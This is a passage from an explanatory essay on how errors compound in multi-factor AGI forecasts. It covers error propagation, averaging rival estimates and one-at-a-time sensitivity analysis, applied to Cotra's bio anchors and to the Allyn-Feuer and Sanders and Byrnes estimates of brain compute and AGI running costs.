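Each of these estimates is a product of several uncertain numbers. Suppose there are five, and each is equally likely to be twice as high as it should be or half as high. That makes 32 equally likely combinations of errors. In 20 of them, most of the errors cancel and the result is wrong by a factor of 2. In 10 it is wrong by a factor of 8, and in the remaining 2 by a factor of 32. In general,

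typical error of the result = (error of each factor) ^ √(number of factors)

For five factors that are each off by a factor of 2, this gives a typical error of 2^2.24, or about a factor of 5. If each is off by a factor of 10, the typical error is a factor of about 170. The square root appears because multiplied errors add on a logarithmic scale, where independent errors partly cancel. A chain of rough guesses can therefore be surprisingly accurate if each guess is roughly right.

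The formula fails if the errors are in the same direction. If five factors are each twice too high, the result is 32 times too high, and if each is ten times too high, the result is 100,000 times too high. Both brain estimates run this risk. Byrnes chose low values from Carlsmith's ranges and then argued for dividing the result by 100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from 10^15 and made two large changes, both upward. Each choice has an argument behind it, but people tend to find arguments more convincing when they support the answer they already expect. In Cotra's forecast, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a large error about algorithms came on top of several smaller ones in the same direction.

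The formula also can't account for a factor that someone has left out. Leaving a factor out is the same as setting it to 1, which may be wrong by any amount. For example, Cotra's calculation left out the growing length of training runs. Byrnes considers memory, but one of his main doubts is that an AGI may need 10 to 100 terabytes, as a count of the brain's synapses would suggest. If so, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes would fall short by a factor of 400 to 4,000, even if his figure for its speed is accurate.

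### What averaging can do

When several methods measure the same quantity and their errors are independent, averaging their results reduces the error. If four methods are each typically wrong by a factor of 10, their average on a logarithmic scale is typically wrong by a factor of about 3. Averaging helps less when the methods share an input. For example, two brain estimates that use the same synapse count will both be too high if that count is too high.

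Averaging rival hypotheses can lead to a wrong conclusion. The average of 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP/s on a logarithmic scale is 10^17, which is neither Byrnes's answer nor Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. (The ordinary average is 5×10^19, which is almost entirely determined by the higher figure.) Someone who thinks each of the two estimates has a 50% chance of being right should conclude that there is a 50% chance that $25 an hour would have been enough in 2023. If they averaged the estimates first, they would get 10^17 FLOP/s, or $250 an hour, and wrongly conclude that $25 an hour would certainly not have been enough.

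It is therefore better to keep the hypotheses separate, work out what follows from each and then weight the results by how likely each hypothesis is, as Cotra did with her anchors. But if none of the anchors is close to the truth, any combination of them will be close only by luck.

### Changing one input at a time

A long calculation can make every input seem equally important. This was nostalgebraist's complaint about Cotra's model, which he thought depended mainly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. He praised her for admitting how little time she had spent on algorithms, but complained that she had focused on the wrong things. Scott Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and a model can still be useful if it works out what follows from them. He still thinks nostalgebraist was right about the general problem,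 although the decisive input turned out to be algorithms rather than the price of hardware.

A simple test can find the inputs that most affect an estimate. The analyst first calculates the result using the best guess for every input, then tries the lowest and highest values that seem reasonable for each input in turn, keeping the others at their best guesses, and notes how far the result moves.

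If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, getting from GPT-3 to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor takes 20 years. Making the requirement 1,000 times lower cuts the wait to 14 years, while raising the growth rate to 10.7-fold a year cuts it to 11. A threefold error in the growth rate therefore matters more here than a thousandfold error in the requirement.

The same example shows why Marius Hobbhahn thought fixed rates made Cotra's model overconfident. If the growth rate could be anywhere from 3.6 to 10.7, the wait could be anywhere from 11 to 20 years, even if the requirement is known exactly. Using ranges instead would also have made it possible to measure how much each input contributed to the uncertainty, which might have drawn attention to algorithms sooner.

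Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use ranges for the computing requirement and the price of computation. From these, they get a 16% chance that an AGI will cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043. They multiply this by nine other probabilities to get 0.4%. The table shows how the 16% and the 0.4% change when one input changes and the other nine probabilities stay the same.

| Change | Chance of running costs below $25 an hour | Overall chance by 2043 |
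|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0.4% |
| Computation gets exactly 10 times cheaper | 10% | 0.25% |
| Computation gets exactly 100 times cheaper | 20% | 0.5% |
| Combinations that cost exactly $25 count as cheap enough | 25% | 0.6% |
| The brain runs at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, with the same spread around it | 66% | 1.6% |
| Running costs are certain to be low enough | 100% | 2.5% |

The brain figure matters far more than the forecast for chips. Lowering it by one order of magnitude adds ten percentage points to the chance of low running costs, and serious estimates differ by five or more orders of magnitude. But even if Byrnes is completely right about the hardware, the overall chance only rises to 2.5%, because most of the paper's pessimism comes from the other nine probabilities.

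Changing one input at a time can be misleading when the inputs are linked, as they are here. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 46% chance that manufacturers can make enough chips and power stations can supply their electricity, and say this would be easy if each AGI needed little computing power. Treating that step as certain too raises the overall chance to about 5%.

Christiano objected more broadly to multiplying the probabilities of the steps, because a war or a chip shortage makes AGI harder to build by a given date but not impossible, and an unexpectedly good algorithm could make up for either. He compared the method to adding five random numbers and concluding that the total is above average only if all five are. Sanders answered that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, and that the figure for war is the chance of avoiding a war that delays AGI beyond 2043, not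 the chance of avoiding war altogether. But he also said such events would be much less likely to delay AGI past 2043 if it turned out to be easy and was on track to come early. A low computing requirement would make early AGI more likely, so it should raise several of the other probabilities too. The 5% is therefore probably still too low for someone who accepts Byrnes's figure.
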